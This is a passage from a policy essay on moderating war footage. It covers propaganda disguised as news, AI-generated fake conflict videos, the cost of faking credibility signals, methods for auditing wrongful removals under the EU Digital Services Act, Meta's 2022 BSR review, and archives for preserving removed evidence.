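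People with that knowledge are hardest to find for small languages. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas earlier ones covered around 80 languages. Coverage means that a system can process a language, and Meta has not published error rates for each one. A caption in a little-used dialect may be the only evidence that a film is meant to condemn a killing, and a model that misses one negation or one word of mourning could mistake the caption for praise.

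Filters can treat groups unequally even in a well-covered language. In Chance and Chang's study of English posts, the models did worst on a slur reclaimed within Black communities. In tests by Gligorić and colleagues, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of replies defending Jews against hate speech, but about 1% of those defending women. Better translation would not remove differences like these, and a single accuracy figure for a whole language would not show them.

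## Exceptions and how they are abused

In early 2024 a group of Islamic State supporters called War and Media set up Facebook, YouTube and X accounts that imitated CNN and the Al Jazeera Centre for Studies. Its eight newscasts, in Arabic and English, had the broadcasters' branding and a news ticker. After gunmen killed 143 people at Crocus City Hall in Moscow, the group used the fake channels to spread the Islamic State's account of the attack. In *‘CNN’, the Caliphate News Network*, Ayad (2024) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which tracks extremism online, reports that these videos drew 9,400 views on Facebook and 3,200 shares.

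A loophole is an exception that people it was not written for can easily claim. An exception for news is a loophole if adding a logo and a ticker to a video is enough to claim it. In an honest borderline case, the poster has the purpose that the exception protects, and the doubt is about the content of the post. The user who posted the Al-Shifa Hospital video wanted to raise awareness, and Meta was unsure only whether internal organs were visible.

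A false post is not always an abuse of an exception. In autumn 2025, large accounts reshared a video of a mother with three children, supposedly cowering before fighters of Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) during the capture of El Fasher. DW examined the claim in *How fake content about the Sudan war spreads* (2025). The footage was real but had been online for more than a month before the city fell, according to EBU Spotlight's *Sudan's 'forgotten war' sparks fake viral content*. DW's Arabic speakers concluded from the dialogue that the men were probably army soldiers. Many people who shared the video presumably believed the caption and wanted to help, so the exception for raising awareness was meant for them, even though their posts misinformed others.

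### Propaganda presented as news

Ayad, Khan and al-Tamimi (2022), in *The Terror Times*, found 38 outlets that supported the Islamic State while presenting themselves as independent news. They had 108,268 followers across five platforms, and videos on their Facebook pages drew about a million views in a year. The outlets mostly republished reports from the group's official channels with its branding removed. Platforms closed several outlets in February 2022 after the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) reported them, but those outlets rebuilt audiences in the tens of thousands. The researchers blamed platforms' inability to verify media sources.

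*Coordinating Through Chaos* (Ayad, 2026) describes a single Telegram channel that recast Islamic State news as "objective" reporting and had 287,131 subscribers, more than twice the combined following of all 38 outlets in 2022. The study followed 500 accounts, channels and websites for a month and did not measure the network's total size.

Neither study shows that an exception for news kept these accounts online. Many supporters did not disguise their accounts. In *Forgetting the basics?*, McCafferty (2026) identified 158 Facebook accounts that shared the group's propaganda, mostly with its official branding. Forty-eight had its flag or other symbols of support in their profile pictures. Together they had 375,788 followers, though some people may have followed several, and all 158 were still active in March. A stricter exception would not have removed these accounts, because Facebook was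 failing to enforce the basic rule.

There is less evidence about token condemnation, in which someone posts an execution film for its admirers and adds a line of disapproval to protect the post. One execution film that Ayad describes in the 2026 study was posted as a joke, without condemnation or a warning label, and drew 7,800 views. Hamad (2026), in *The Weaponization of Social Media in Sudan's War*, describes videos of killings that people posted to celebrate or threaten. People who can post such films openly have little reason to pretend to condemn them, so token condemnation might become more common if enforcement improved.

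Nobody seems to have measured how often people get an exception under false pretences. The ISD studies count only the accounts that researchers found, and fact-checkers count only the claims they chose to investigate. Measuring the rate would require a random sample of the posts that a platform left up under an exception, and a way to establish why each person posted.

### AI-made scenes of war

After El Fasher fell in October 2025, a TikTok account that had specialised in AI-made clips of toddlers and cats switched to videos about Sudan. In *A Wave of AI-Generated Videos Surges Amid Sudan War*, Boufous (2025) counted 21 videos in a week, showing hungry children and weeping women, only one of which disclosed the use of AI. A clip of a woman pleading for help among ruins passed 30 million views. A second account had posted about 37 videos of the war and also disclosed the use of AI in only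 one.

The same clips are also presented as footage of different disasters. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found an AI-made clip of a mass funeral that people had first attributed to an earthquake in Afghanistan and later to Sudan. Thompson (2026) reports in *FAKE Video Of Hands Sticking Out Of The Ground* that an AI-made video supposedly showing Sudanese people buried alive had existed since at least February 2026.

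Some people who make AI-generated videos disclose it. Miller (2025), in *Video Of Soldiers Menacing Mother And Child NOT Real Sudan Conflict Image*, reports that one maker posted a video of soldiers menacing a Sudanese mother and child, then added "AI generated video" to the description a day later. This is closer to a borderline case than to abuse, but people who copied the video before then had no reason to add the label to their own posts.

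Most of these clips need no exception, because footage of a weeping woman doesn't break rules on graphic violence. They rely on viewers' trust in documentation, and they damage that trust for everyone. On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit a school in Minab, Iran, and the authorities reported about 170 deaths. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-made, but later checks confirmed that it was authentic. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) also describes Saeed Ismail, a displaced man in Gaza who went online to raise money for food. Strangers accused him of being an AI creation because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled, as it often is on cheap textiles. WITNESS treats accepting fakes and rejecting real footage as symptoms of the same failure.

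A platform may do little about a fake that poses as news. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers that claimed to be a news source posted an AI-made video of ruined buildings, labelled as live from the Israeli city of Haifa. It drew more than 700,000 views. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), six users reported the video and a classifier sent it to outside fact-checkers the same day, but nobody reviewed it. Meta said the post broke none of its rules on misinformation. Meta investigated the people behind the page only after the Board asked about it. It disabled three accounts for faked engagement, false identity and links to a disabled account, which took down the page. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money from its viewers.

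### What a signal costs to fake

*Strategic Classification* (2015) models this kind of problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury designs a classifier, and Contestant can alter the input before Jury classifies it, but each change reduces Contestant's payoff. Contestant makes a change only if the gain from a favourable verdict exceeds that loss. A caption, a profession or a camera's data therefore helps a platform recognise documentation only if the burden of faking it outweighs the faker's benefit from keeping the post up.

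| Signal | What a faker needs | Why an honest witness may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | One sentence | Haste, injury or fear |
| Stated profession | A choice from a menu | Witnesses are often not professionals |
| Account history | Months of posts, or someone else's account | A new account for safety, or an old one that the platform closed |
| Camera provenance data | A suitable camera or a flaw in the system | An ordinary phone |
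| Independent uploads | Several different films that agree | Nobody else filmed, or nobody else could get online |
| Vouching organisation | A body that will risk its name | No contacts |

If a filter favors posts with captions that condemn the content, anyone can exploit it by writing such a caption. Claiming a profession is about as easy. Ayad's 2026 study found 105 pro-Islamic State accounts that used Facebook's "professional mode", which offers ordinary users tools for building an audience, and 96 of them called themselves "digital creators".

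An account's history takes time to build and can expose a faker, as posts of toddlers and cats did in Sudan. But the page that posted the Haifa video had a large following, and Ayad and colleagues found hundreds of hacked accounts that Islamic State supporters had repurposed.

Provenance data record a file's history, such as which device or program made it and how it was later edited. The main standard, from the industry coalition C2PA, lets a camera attach a cryptographic signature to each picture. A signature can be faked, though less easily than a caption. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon revoked all the C2PA certificates it had issued in 2025 because someone had shown that its cameras could sign images fraudulently. Online checking tools still accepted images from cameras whose certificates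 had been revoked, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

Even a valid signature shows only where a file came from. A fighter who films an execution to boast could obtain the same signature as a reporter. A missing signature means little, because users can easily strip the data and many AI tools never add it. The Oversight Board found that Meta could use such data to automatically label only still images, and that labels on video depended on specialists or on disclosure by the uploader. The people behind the Haifa video were unlikely to disclose anything.

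Agreement between independent uploads is much harder to fake, because the films must show the same event from different positions without contradiction. Satellite images can also corroborate them, as they did for the killings in El Fasher. Copies do not count as independent uploads, however many there are. Versions of the Haifa video, for example, appeared on several platforms. This signal is also slow, because the second film may arrive a day later, or a filter may already have removed it.

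An organisation that vouches for a post risks its reputation, which makes its word valuable. The European Media Freedom Act gives professional media this kind of standing. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA)* (2026), a very large platform must notify them, explain its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply before it removes their content under its own rules.

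Outlets claim this status by ticking boxes in a questionnaire. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) does not let a platform reject a declaration for lack of supporting documents. Platforms must publish the declarations, and regulators, fact-checkers and civil society groups can challenge them. An outlet must give its legal name, which excludes anonymous residents, and must answer to a regulator or follow a recognised system of editorial standards, such as a press council's. Freelancers can qualify.

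A source's official status is a poor substitute for having someone independent vouch for its footage. Russian military units have posted AI-made videos that show them capturing Ukrainian towns they did not control, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Bern's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) finds that Russian sources increasingly rely on such videos. Fake footage can also illustrate a true claim. In 2025 Israel's foreign minister shared a video of a strike on Evin Prison in Tehran that forensic analysts later judged to be probably AI-made, although Israel had struck the prison.

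### Why strict exceptions fail witnesses

The signals that are hardest to fake are also the ones that an anonymous witness in a war zone is least able to supply. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) analyses the general problem by modelling a classifier that must apply one rule to two groups, one of which finds it harder to change the features the classifier uses.

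In an example with invented numbers, a platform scores each claim to an exception from 0 to 1 by how well the available signals support it. A claim deserves the exception if it would score at least 0.4 without any effort by the poster to raise the score. Every poster is willing to spend up to one unit of effort to keep a post up. A well-equipped outlet needs two units of effort per full point of score, so it can raise its score by up to 0.5. A witness needs five units per point, so they can raise theirs by only up to 0.2.

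The right threshold would be 0.9 if every poster were a well-equipped outlet, because an outlet that barely deserves the exception can reach that score, and 0.6 if every poster were a witness. At 0.75 the platform wrongly accepts outlets that started between 0.25 and 0.4, and wrongly rejects witnesses who started between 0.4 and 0.55. No single threshold suits both groups, and Hu and colleagues show that the classifier's best strategy always errs in favour of the group that can raise its scores more easily, even if the designer knows how hard it is for each group to do so.

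In a war, newsrooms have the staff, cameras and time to meet strict requirements for an exception, but so do the media teams of armies and armed groups. A strict rule can therefore exclude witnesses and still admit organised propagandists, unless it relies on signals that they cannot obtain with money and patience.

A platform could make it easier for witnesses to satisfy its filter, for instance by giving them a free camera app that signs their files. Hu and colleagues find that such subsidies can make the classifier more accurate, but in some cases leave both the subsidized group and the other group worse off. The designer changes the rule in response to the subsidy, so people may have to meet a higher standard. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, name content moderation as a setting where minority groups often need more effort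 to satisfy a classifier. They show that standard fairness constraints, such as accepting equal shares of each group, do not necessarily narrow this gap in effort, and propose training the classifier to reduce it directly.

### Should exceptions stay narrow?

The argument for narrow exceptions has four premises: people will exploit any exception that is easy to claim, platforms cannot tell false claims from honest ones at the scale of their traffic, false claims do serious harm, and narrowing an exception prevents more harm than it causes.

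The fake newscasts support the premise about exploitation, although the 158 openly branded accounts suggest that weak enforcement is currently a bigger problem. The premise about scale holds for a single captioned post, but less so for a whole account. Meta found grounds to disable the Haifa page administrators' accounts once it looked at the page. The harm ranges from recruitment for an armed group to a stranger's misplaced sympathy.

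The last premise is the weakest. Narrow exceptions don't stop fakes that break no rule, and they keep real footage out of view. EBU Spotlight attributes the spread of Sudanese fakes to demand for footage exceeding the little that was available. About two-thirds of Sudanese people had no internet access even before the war, according to AFP's *Sudan's parallel war on social media* (2025). Platforms that remove footage uploaded by the remaining third leave more room for fakes. The argument still holds for unedited propaganda and calls to violence, where a false claim can get people killed and a genuine reporter can add context.

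For other footage, a platform can require more proof for greater benefits. A plausible caption could be enough to keep a graphic video up behind a warning screen. If other uploads corroborate the video, the platform could lift limits on its reach, and if an organisation supports it, the platform could require human review before any removal. A liar who writes a good caption would gain only a post with a warning screen and a small audience. But most witnesses would get the same limited treatment as liars, at least at first. This approach also fails for material that does harm even when few people see it, such as instructions for an attack.

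Limiting a post's reach is gentler than removing it but can destroy its news value. The Oversight Board considered limiting reach disproportionate for the Al-Shifa video. In the Haifa case, some members wanted Meta to demote or stop recommending posts that carry its labels for deceptive media, because the labels alone do not reduce distribution. Such limits are easier to justify for a fake than for real footage of unknown origin. They also do little against networks that already have an audience. Ayad found pro-Islamic State accounts that used Facebook comments to direct followers to groups on Telegram, WhatsApp and SimpleX, another messaging service.

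People who know the conflict can recognise what a filter misses. DW needed speakers of the right kind of Arabic to identify the soldiers in the video of the mother, and Hamad reports that Sudanese influencers use colloquial Arabic because moderators understand it poorly. Ayad and colleagues recommend more moderators with expertise in the language and region.

Reviewers who know a war well are scarce, and their work is slow. The Sudanese verification outlet Beam Reports published roughly 40 fact-checks between May and July 2025, according to AFP. One TikTok account posted 21 videos in a week. Those who know a war best may also favour one side, so a platform would need reviewers from several communities and a record of their disagreements. It also has to respond to what they report. Many of Meta's Trusted Partners, outside groups that alert it to dangerous content, told the Oversight Board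 that Meta had become less responsive.

Penalties for repeated false claims would make lying riskier without demanding more proof from a first-time witness. 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026) reports that since March 2026 X has suspended creators from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they post AI-made videos of armed conflict without saying so, and permanently if they do it again. They can still share the videos. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) notes that the rule covers only paid creators, and that X finds violations through users' notes or data left by AI tools.

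Meta told the Oversight Board that it penalises people for failing to disclose AI only after repeated failures and a referral to specialists. It has not published the criteria. The Board asked it to, and Meta replied on 8 May 2026 that it was still assessing whether that was feasible, according to Mansour in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*.

Financial penalties may deter people who make fakes for money, but a propagandist with ten spare accounts loses little when a platform closes one. A witness may have only one account, with years of footage on it. Platforms should therefore penalize people only when a competent reviewer finds that they lied. If a platform counted every claim its filter rejected, a witness whose true claims the filter kept rejecting would look like a repeat offender.

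## Auditing filters for wrongful removal

In a filter audit, someone outside the team that runs the filter checks how often it wrongly removes documentation and whose documentation it removes. Platforms publish a lot about their moderation, including estimates of their own mistakes, but almost none of it provides this information.

### What the published figures miss

Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts on Facebook and Instagram, and that about one in ten of its removals were mistakes. The figures are compatible because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post. By the end of June 2026, precision, the share of removals that are correct, averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

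Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains the method. People label a sample of removed posts as violating or permitted, sometimes with two labellers per post and a third to settle disagreements. This is a sound way to estimate an overall rate, but it produces one worldwide figure for many different rules.

Wrongful removals of war footage barely affect precision measured across all removals. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 23.8 million removals in the EU in the first half of 2025, not counting advertisements and Marketplace listings. Almost half were for spam, and only 26,177, or 0.11%, were for violent and graphic content. If all 26,177 had been wrong, precision would have been only 0.11 percentage points lower than if all had been right.

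Removal counts do not show which removals were mistakes. They can also leave out posts that stay online but reach few people. In *The Hidden Risks of Platform Control Over Historical Memory*, Gribanova (2025) considers this omission a central weakness of transparency reports. Facebook's EU report does include such cases, listing 284,781 demotions of violent and graphic content, all automated and about eleven for every removal. It does not show how many of them affected documentation.

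Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission. Appeal statistics like these leave out people who cannot appeal because they are dead, jailed or offline. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 1,000 posts in a peaceful city and 1,000 in a besieged one. If 200 people in the peaceful city and ten in the besieged one each successfully appeal one removal, the filter will seem to make twenty times as many mistakes in the peaceful city.

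Company benchmarks can miss mistakes that human reviewers also make. Before Meta lets an AI model enforce its rules, it compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, so a misunderstanding they share counts as correct. Meta has also begun to use AI to estimate how much violating content is on its platforms, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), so the same mistakes could affect both the filter and the measurement.

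A platform that removes half as much content will make about half as many wrongful removals even if its filter is no more accurate, so a drop in mistakes does not prove that the filter has improved. In 2025 Meta reported roughly 50% fewer enforcement mistakes in the United States but did not explain the calculation, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Over the same period, Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million.

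### How many posts an audit needs

Suppose documentation makes up 0.1% of removals, about the share of violent and graphic content in Facebook's EU figures. A random sample of 10,000 removals would contain about ten pieces of documentation. If experts judged three of those ten removals wrong, the true error rate for documentation could plausibly be from 7% to 65%.

The number of items needed for a given margin of error is approximately

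n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected error rate, e is the margin, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For an error rate near 30% and a margin of five percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.0025, or about 323. An auditor who drew removals at random would need about 323,000 of them to find that many pieces of documentation, so the sample has to come from conflict material on purpose.

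The auditor could start with a pool of all posts removed in a given period that came from accounts in the conflict region or mentioned places there. If one in ten posts in the pool were documentation, a random draw of 3,230 would contain about 323. The draw must be random, because an auditor who picks cases that look unjust will find a high error rate however good the filter is. The pool will still miss some material, such as a clip without a caption from an account that hides its location.

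A sample of 323 items gives a single error rate for the pool it was drawn from. Comparing Arabic with Hebrew would take about 323 items in each language, and even then only a difference of more than about seven percentage points would be clear.

An auditor who samples only removals also cannot tell what share of all documentation the filter takes down. Suppose residents try to upload 10,000 videos of a siege. If the filter removes 40, 12 of them wrongly, the error rate among removals is 30%. If it removes 4,000, 1,200 of them wrongly, the rate is the same, but the public loses a hundred times as many permitted videos. To distinguish these cases, the auditor also needs a sample of all attempted uploads, including videos the filter blocked before they appeared.

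### Ways to test a filter

People who know the region and its languages should judge the sampled posts without seeing the platform's decision. They should assess whether a post broke the platform's rules separately from whether it has value as evidence. Otherwise the audit would count the removal of execution footage from El Fasher as correct without recording the loss of evidence. At least two experts should judge each post, and the auditor should publish how often they disagreed. The audit also depends on the company to supply the posts, which only it holds and may already have erased.

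Outside archives can check for removals without the companies' cooperation, as Syrian Archive did each month and Human Rights Watch did when it counted dead links. These checks could not show who had removed a post. A company could look up each dead address in its logs and report whether a filter, a reviewer or the owner took the post down. The comparison would still leave out everything that disappeared before an archive could copy it.

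Test uploads can show what triggers a filter. An auditor could extend the BBC's experiment by posting comparable clips from new and established accounts, with and without captions that condemn the violence. Each version needs its own clip, because hash matching could block later copies of the first one. Hash matching could also block a witness who posts the same clip, so the auditor should use footage that nobody else is likely to upload. Test accounts may break the platform's terms, and a company that recognises them could treat them more carefully than ordinary accounts.

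A hidden test set, which could consist of matched pairs like those described for training, allows a more controlled comparison. The auditor runs the set through the filter in use and counts how often it removes the permitted version of a pair. The set must stay secret because a company that trained on it could raise its score without improving on other footage, and propagandists could copy the captions that passed. Since secrecy requires the public to trust the auditor, the auditor can publish the method, the results and a few retired clips, replace part of the set each round, and let a regulator inspect the rest. The set is still an artificial mixture, so its error rate will not match the rate among real uploads.

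Records of threshold changes help auditors review removals made during crises. For each change, a company would log the date, rule, region, old and new values, reason and planned end date. An auditor could then sample the posts the change affected, which are those that scored between the two thresholds. In the earlier example of a lowered threshold, ten of every eleven such posts were documentation.

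The log must also cover new models and reworded instructions, since these can change decisions while the threshold stays the same. Meta attributed a fall in violent and graphic content on Facebook in late 2025 to "adjustments" to its detection technology but did not describe them. In the same quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals, which an auditor who sampled a different month would have missed.

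### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU already obliges platforms to do some of this. The final text of the Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) contains most of the duties below. The strictest apply to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU.

| Articles | Duty of the platform | Limit for documentation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 42 | Publish the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools, with a breakdown by official EU language for very large platforms | Arabic, Farsi and Ukrainian are not official EU languages |
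| 17 and 24 | Give users a statement of reasons, including any use of automation, and send it to a public database | The database holds no copy of the post |
| 20 | Accept complaints for at least six months, with qualified staff supervising decisions | Someone must be able to complain |
| 21 | Cooperate with certified outside dispute bodies | Their decisions are not binding |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year | The auditor need not publish an error rate for war footage |
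| 40 | Give data to regulators and to researchers whom they approve | The research must concern risks in the EU |

Article 37 protects auditors' independence by barring fees that depend on the result and excluding auditors who sold the platform related services in the previous year. Auditors must also have access to all relevant data and premises. They check whether the platform complies with the Act, including the duty to apply its rules with due regard for fundamental rights, so they could examine the removal of war footage.

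Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act offers the best route to removed posts. It also gives nonprofit groups easier access to data, but only to data that is still public. Researchers who want non-public data must belong to a research organisation, so an archive such as Mnemonic would probably need a university partner. A study of footage from Sudan would also have to show a connection with risks in the EU, for example through Sudanese users who live there.

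The Act covers services offered to people and organisations in the EU, so a resident of El Fasher or Gaza whose film is removed probably has no right to a statement of reasons or an outside review.

### What the reports of 2025 and 2026 reveal

The DSA transparency reports for the second half of 2025 were the first to follow a common template, which the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents as a way to compare platforms. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the reports of eight platforms and collected the figures the platforms gave for their automated systems. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct, and recall is the share of violations that the system found.

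| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| TikTok | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| YouTube (user videos) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.0015 |

YouTube's accuracy figure of 99% is almost meaningless. If YouTube calculated all three figures on the same videos, about 1.1% of the videos broke the rules, and the system found fewer than two in every 1,000 of the rule-breaking videos. A filter that never flagged anything would have been just as accurate. The precision figure is more informative because it implies that about one flag in seven was wrong. None of these figures is specific to violent content.

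Only four of the eight platforms reported results by language, and only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country. *Trading nuance for scale* (2025) finds that the public database also lacks data on language.

The database is also unreliable on automation, which matters most for determining whether a filter removed something. The eight platforms sent it 630 million statements of reasons in those six months. Facebook and Instagram marked none of theirs as fully automated, although Meta's reports describe extensive automation. YouTube reported taking almost 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative, but the database contains only about 170,000 of them. The statements do not include a link to the post, so an outsider cannot look up a removed film and judge the decision.

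In Facebook's report for the first half of 2025, automated systems made 11,468 of the 26,177 removals for violent and graphic content, or 44%, compared with 81% of removals under all rules. For content about dangerous individuals and organisations, the rule most likely to affect footage of armed groups, the share was 71%. These figures are for the EU, so they probably include little of what people post from war zones.

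Outside dispute bodies have seen few such cases. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body certified under Article 21, reviews platforms' decisions for users in the EU free of charge. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026.

The Centre examined 14 removals for violent and graphic content and overturned six. With so few cases, the underlying overturn rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 71%, and the cases may not be representative because users chose which to bring. The Centre also overturned 22 of 36 removals under rules on dangerous organisations.

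Appeals Centre Europe ruled for the user by default in 72% of its decisions because the platform had not supplied the content. These default rulings do not show whether the removal was right. More than 5,000 disputes over closed accounts were eligible for review, but the Centre received the relevant content in fewer than 150 of them.

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had broken the Digital Services Act's rules on illegal content, moderation and transparency (Çelebi, 2025, *EU says Facebook and Instagram violate the Digital Services Act*).

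### The 2022 review of Meta

The closest thing to a public audit of wrongful removal in a war is the assessment, mentioned earlier, that Meta commissioned from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) on the Oversight Board's recommendation. It covers May 2021, when protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to rocket attacks by Hamas and Israeli air strikes on Gaza. BSR's staff interviewed Meta employees and affected users, analysed internal data and examined individual cases.

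BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also flagged potentially violating posts at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. BSR attributed this largely to rules that reflect US terrorism law and to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. The lack of a Hebrew classifier also led Meta to miss more violations in Hebrew. Meta also wrongly removed Israeli posts and missed incitement against Israelis.

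BSR suggested two causes for Meta to investigate. Meta's classifiers might be less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, and its system might send posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect. On peak days, reviewers also faced up to ten times the usual number of cases. Wrongful removals led to penalties that reduced the reach of activists' and journalists' accounts, and those penalties stayed in place for users who had not appealed.

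An audit that examined only classifier scores would have missed one of the worst mistakes, which a person caused. An employee of a Meta contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Meta then hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, from search results.

BSR judged the bias it found to be unintentional. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights groups welcomed the review but described Meta's censorship of Palestinians as "constant and deliberate". BSR relied on material and staff that Meta made available, so it may have missed evidence of intent. But the missing Hebrew classifier and the dialect problem could explain much of the difference without intentional bias.

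In its review, BSR could not determine what the removal rates should have been, because nobody had data on how much content in each language broke the rules. BSR published no error rates because Meta's data did not meet the standard for detailed disclosure, and it stated that its findings were not an audit.

In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, one as in progress and four as closed without further action. The 16 include four that Meta had completed before the review and at least one that it had agreed to implement only in part. The most relevant change came in November 2024, when Meta began sending Arabic posts to reviewers likely to understand the dialect. That was three and a half years after the events and more than a year into the war in Gaza. Meta expects this to reduce errors but has given no measurements.

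Meta is still working on counting the posts it removes at governments' request. It dropped a plan to give users more specific explanations for penalties, citing higher priorities. BSR had recommended a team or procedure to measure both wrongful removals and missed violations during a crisis, but the final update gives no figures for either.

### Privacy, security and cost

Companies have told civil society groups that sharing removed content would be illegal, according to Human Rights Watch. Sharing it does raise privacy concerns, since the posts may show prisoners, victims of abuse, or witnesses who could face reprisals. However, platforms already send removed posts to Appeals Centre Europe, which reviewed nearly 600 in a year, and Article 40 requires researchers to show that they can protect personal data. An auditor could also view the posts on the company's own systems without taking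 copies.

The comparison with Appeals Centre Europe is imperfect because people in an audit sample, unlike its users, did not ask for a review. Removing account names would protect them, but an account's history can be the best sign of why someone posted a film. A reasonable compromise is to show experts the post and caption first and reveal account details only if they need them to decide.

The security objection is strongest against releasing thresholds and test clips, which could help propagandists evade a filter. It is weak against releasing error rates, because knowing that a filter wrongly removes 30% of Arabic war footage would not help anyone get a propaganda film past it. Under Article 40, a platform has 15 days to object that a request for data would endanger its security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to provide suitable data, and the regulator decides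 within another 15 days.

Cost is a common reason for doing less. Meta cited limited "resourcing and capacity" when it dropped BSR's recommendation to track hate speech by the group it targets. It has also cut its EU moderation staff from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900, according to Drecksler (2026), who writes a newsletter on online commerce.

An audit of one conflict need not be large. If screening 3,230 posts takes one minute each, and three experts each spend ten minutes on every one of the 323 pieces of documentation, the work takes about 215 hours, or between five and six weeks for one person. Retrieving and securing the posts, supporting people who watch violent footage all day, and covering more languages would add to that. The expense is still small for a company with thousands of moderators. It would be a greater burden for a small platform, which could share a panel of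 experts with others.

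## Preserving what is removed

Outside auditors, prosecutors and historians can examine a removed post only if the company still has it. Preservation means keeping a verifiable copy of a post after it is removed from public view, so that someone can later show what it contained and that nobody has altered it. Whether people should see a post is a separate question from whether it should exist. Platforms build filters to decide the first, but when a company erases whatever its filter removes, the filter's score decides both. A court may need the execution films from El Fasher, for example, even though they do not belong in anyone's feed.

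On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. The Gambia had filed the case seven years earlier, over violence that began in August 2017. WITNESS's *The truth cannot be erased* (2026) reports that, according to the court, Myanmar had burned and bulldozed the sites of its crimes, breaching a 2020 order to preserve evidence. Platforms had removed graphic videos of the atrocities under their own rules, and much of what survived was on the phones of people who had fled.

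### How an evidence archive works

Designers of an evidence archive, or digital locker, have to decide what triggers a copy, what to store with it, who holds it, who may apply for access, how long to keep it and how to prevent tampering.

In *Social media companies are facing pressure to start archiving war crimes evidence*, Alexa Koenig, who directed the Human Rights Center at Berkeley, described to Thompson a practical trigger for preservation. The company sets a range of dates and a territory, then stores whatever its algorithms remove from within that range. The algorithms already look for graphic content, so they don't need to be trained to recognize war crimes. That would be hard, as Majalla's *Big Tech Can Help Bring War Criminals to Justice* acknowledges, because the term is imprecise and algorithms handle ambiguity badly. The essay, which first appeared in Foreign Affairs, suggests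 concentrating on clear cases such as mass killings and chemical weapons.

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts from a war zone, and 500 of them would help an investigator. A classifier that recognises 60% of the useful posts and wrongly picks 5% of the rest would store 5,275 files and lose 200 useful ones. Keeping everything would lose none, but it would mean storing 19 times as many files, almost all of them of no use to any court. Keeping everything at first and thinning it out later seems better.

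A preservation trigger based on place and date should apply whichever rule the platform used to remove the material. Instagram and Facebook used their nudity rules to remove the picture that users linked to the al-Ahli hospital explosion, so an archive limited to graphic violence would have missed it. The trigger should also cover videos that hash matching blocks during upload, because even if the footage is a duplicate, the account and time of upload are new information.

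The store should hold the file as the user uploaded it, before the platform converts it and strips its metadata. It should also hold the caption, the comments, the account details, the upload time and a record of which rule, model or person removed the post. TRIAL International's *How Meta should approach preserving content depicting potential war crimes* recommends that Meta keep all information associated with such posts and maintain the chain of custody.

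Judges at the ICC told Koenig's team that they would prefer to receive material directly from the company, with its context and metadata intact. Each additional holder lengthens the chain of custody that someone may have to defend in court. But a company has little interest in judging requests from dozens of tribunals, so Koenig's team was also considering an intermediary body with more legal expertise. The company could keep the files while the intermediary decided who could open them.

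According to Koenig, civil society groups spent decades asking for a repository open to everyone. Lawyers objected that some of the material could get people killed. Koenig now argues for separate archives: a public one for history and memory, used by families and teachers; a closed one for legal evidence, used by courts; and one for social scientists who study how propaganda spreads. A video like the one from the Mashhad morgue might belong in both the public and closed archives.

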